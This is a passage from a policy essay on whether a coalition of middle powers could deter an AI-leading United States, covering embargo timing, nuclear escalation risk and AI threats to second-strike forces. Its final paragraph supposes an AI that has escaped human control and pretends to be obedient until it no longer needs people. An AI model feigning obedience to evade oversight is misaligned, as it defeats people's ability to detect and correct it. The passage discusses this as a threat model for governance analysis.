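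The weaker states are also afraid, and the leader could reduce their fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to dominate others. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how their models behave, or use hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. Such measures might make a coalition less willing to risk war, but they would not protect the United States if it stopped and China continued.

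### Relying on nuclear risk

In the example, the embargo accounts for only 16 of the expected loss of 66, and the small risk of catastrophe accounts for the other 50. No middle power could credibly threaten to destroy American cities over an AI project. But it could make what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, because a confrontation that began with an embargo and went on to cyberattacks and missile strikes could escalate out of control.

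The coalition would face the same risk. Suppose a member would lose 80 if the leader succeeded, and the leader has a 50 percent chance of success. The member's expected loss is 40 if it gives way. If confrontation carries a 5 percent risk of a catastrophe in which the member would lose 1,000, its expected loss from confronting the leader is 50, even if doing so were certain to stop the leader. The member would therefore rather give way. It would risk confrontation only if it thought the leader's project was likely enough to end in catastrophe, so the coalition's resolve depends heavily on whether its governments believe the warnings about losing control of AI.

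Few likely coalition members have nuclear weapons of their own. France's force is independent, but Britain relies on American missiles, which the United States helps to maintain. Countries such as Canada or South Korea would share the nuclear danger without controlling the weapons, and would have good reason to leave as the danger grew.

The risk of nuclear war could also grow without anyone threatening it. Horowitz (2026) suggests that nuclear states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of rapid escalation. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage describes a possible "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before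 people can intervene. An AI leader has reason to fear these dangers, but they will deter it from developing AI only if it expects that holding back would reduce them.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear force

Nuclear weapons help the coalition only if they can survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even the most technologically advanced states. If it holds, a country with far better AI still cannot completely dominate its nuclear-armed rivals.

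*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear deterrence may not hold against an AI leader. Disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive, because an attacker has to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy the silos and intercept whatever remains. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military equipment tenfold by automating design, testing and paperwork. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the weaker state can cheaply overwhelm the attacker's missile defences by building more missiles. If an interceptor costs $100,000, the attacker has the advantage. The AI leader could then afford thousands of interceptors in space, radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

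Some of this is doubtful. Pimpale expects lasers on satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres, but current airborne survey lasers reach only tens of metres, even in clear water. Lawfare points out that physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise travels through rough seas, and that hackers cannot directly reach weapons that are not on a network. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that an attempt to disable a large arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads usable.

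Small forces are in more danger than large ones. France and Britain may each have only one submarine at sea. If the leader had a 90 percent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one would survive is 19 percent. That might be enough to deter an attack, because a 19 percent chance of losing 1,000 in a catastrophe is an expected loss of 190, which is more than the whole prize. To bring the chance of any submarine surviving below 5 percent, the leader would need to be about 97.5 percent sure of destroying each one. Against ten submarines, it would need to be about 99.5 percent sure.

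According to the European plan, the leader would probably need more than three to five years to gain such an advantage, even after AI can match people at most mental work. France could use the time to add land-based missiles, perhaps on mobile launchers in partner countries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic and argues that nuclear weapons probably protect countries without comparable AI only for a time. On either view, the coalition would need to start strengthening its forces well before it had proof that they were vulnerable.

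### Whether punishment can come in time

An embargo does its damage gradually. If it does 20 units of damage a year and the leader is two years from success, the leader suffers 40 units before succeeding. If success is six months away, it suffers only 10, and may then be able to make for itself what it used to import. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier work by the treaty's drafters, predicts that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI has automated most AI research. If so, a threat that would have worked two years earlier may have no effect, even though the coalition has become more determined.

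The coalition would do best to act early, when evidence of danger is weakest, because an embargo may be too slow if it waits. Many governments, though, will wait for a clear sign of danger before they give up trade with the United States. Penalties agreed in advance would save weeks or months of debate, but governments would have to adopt them while the danger seemed uncertain. Forethought's switches on American data centres would act much faster than an embargo, but the United States would have to agree to them first, and it has less reason to do so the further ahead it gets.

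Even China might not be able to hold the United States back. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that Chinese threats or attacks will slow American AI by at least six months. A coalition of middle powers would have much weaker armed forces than China, though it would control parts of the chip supply.

### If the leader is a company or an AI

A company is in some ways easier to punish than a state. It needs foreign customers, suppliers and investors, and it has offices and staff under other governments' jurisdiction. Google's AI developer DeepMind, for instance, is based in London. Closing the European, Indian and Japanese markets to a company might cost it a large part of its future income, even if the effect on the American economy was small.

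The risk of nuclear war might affect the company's decisions less, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If the company is worth 100 and a war that destroyed it would cost the world 1,000, a 5 percent risk of that war adds 5 to the owners' expected loss and 50 to the world's. The executives might still worry about their own lives. The company's home government would also probably retaliate on its behalf, as Washington has done for American technology firms in trade disputes, so a coalition would have to influence that government as well. The events of June 2026 suggest that Washington can make AI companies obey, so threatening Washington might have some effect.

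An AI that had escaped human control would be much harder to deter. It might not care about trade, cities or the people who built it, so neither an embargo nor a nuclear threat against its home country would deter it. It might care about the computers it runs on, but having copies of itself elsewhere would make losing them less serious. Brundage warns that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating in the way people are. People would have some leverage over an AI while it still needed them to run power stations and make chips. But it could pretend to be obedient until it no longer needed them, and the coalition might never see the act it had threatened to punish.
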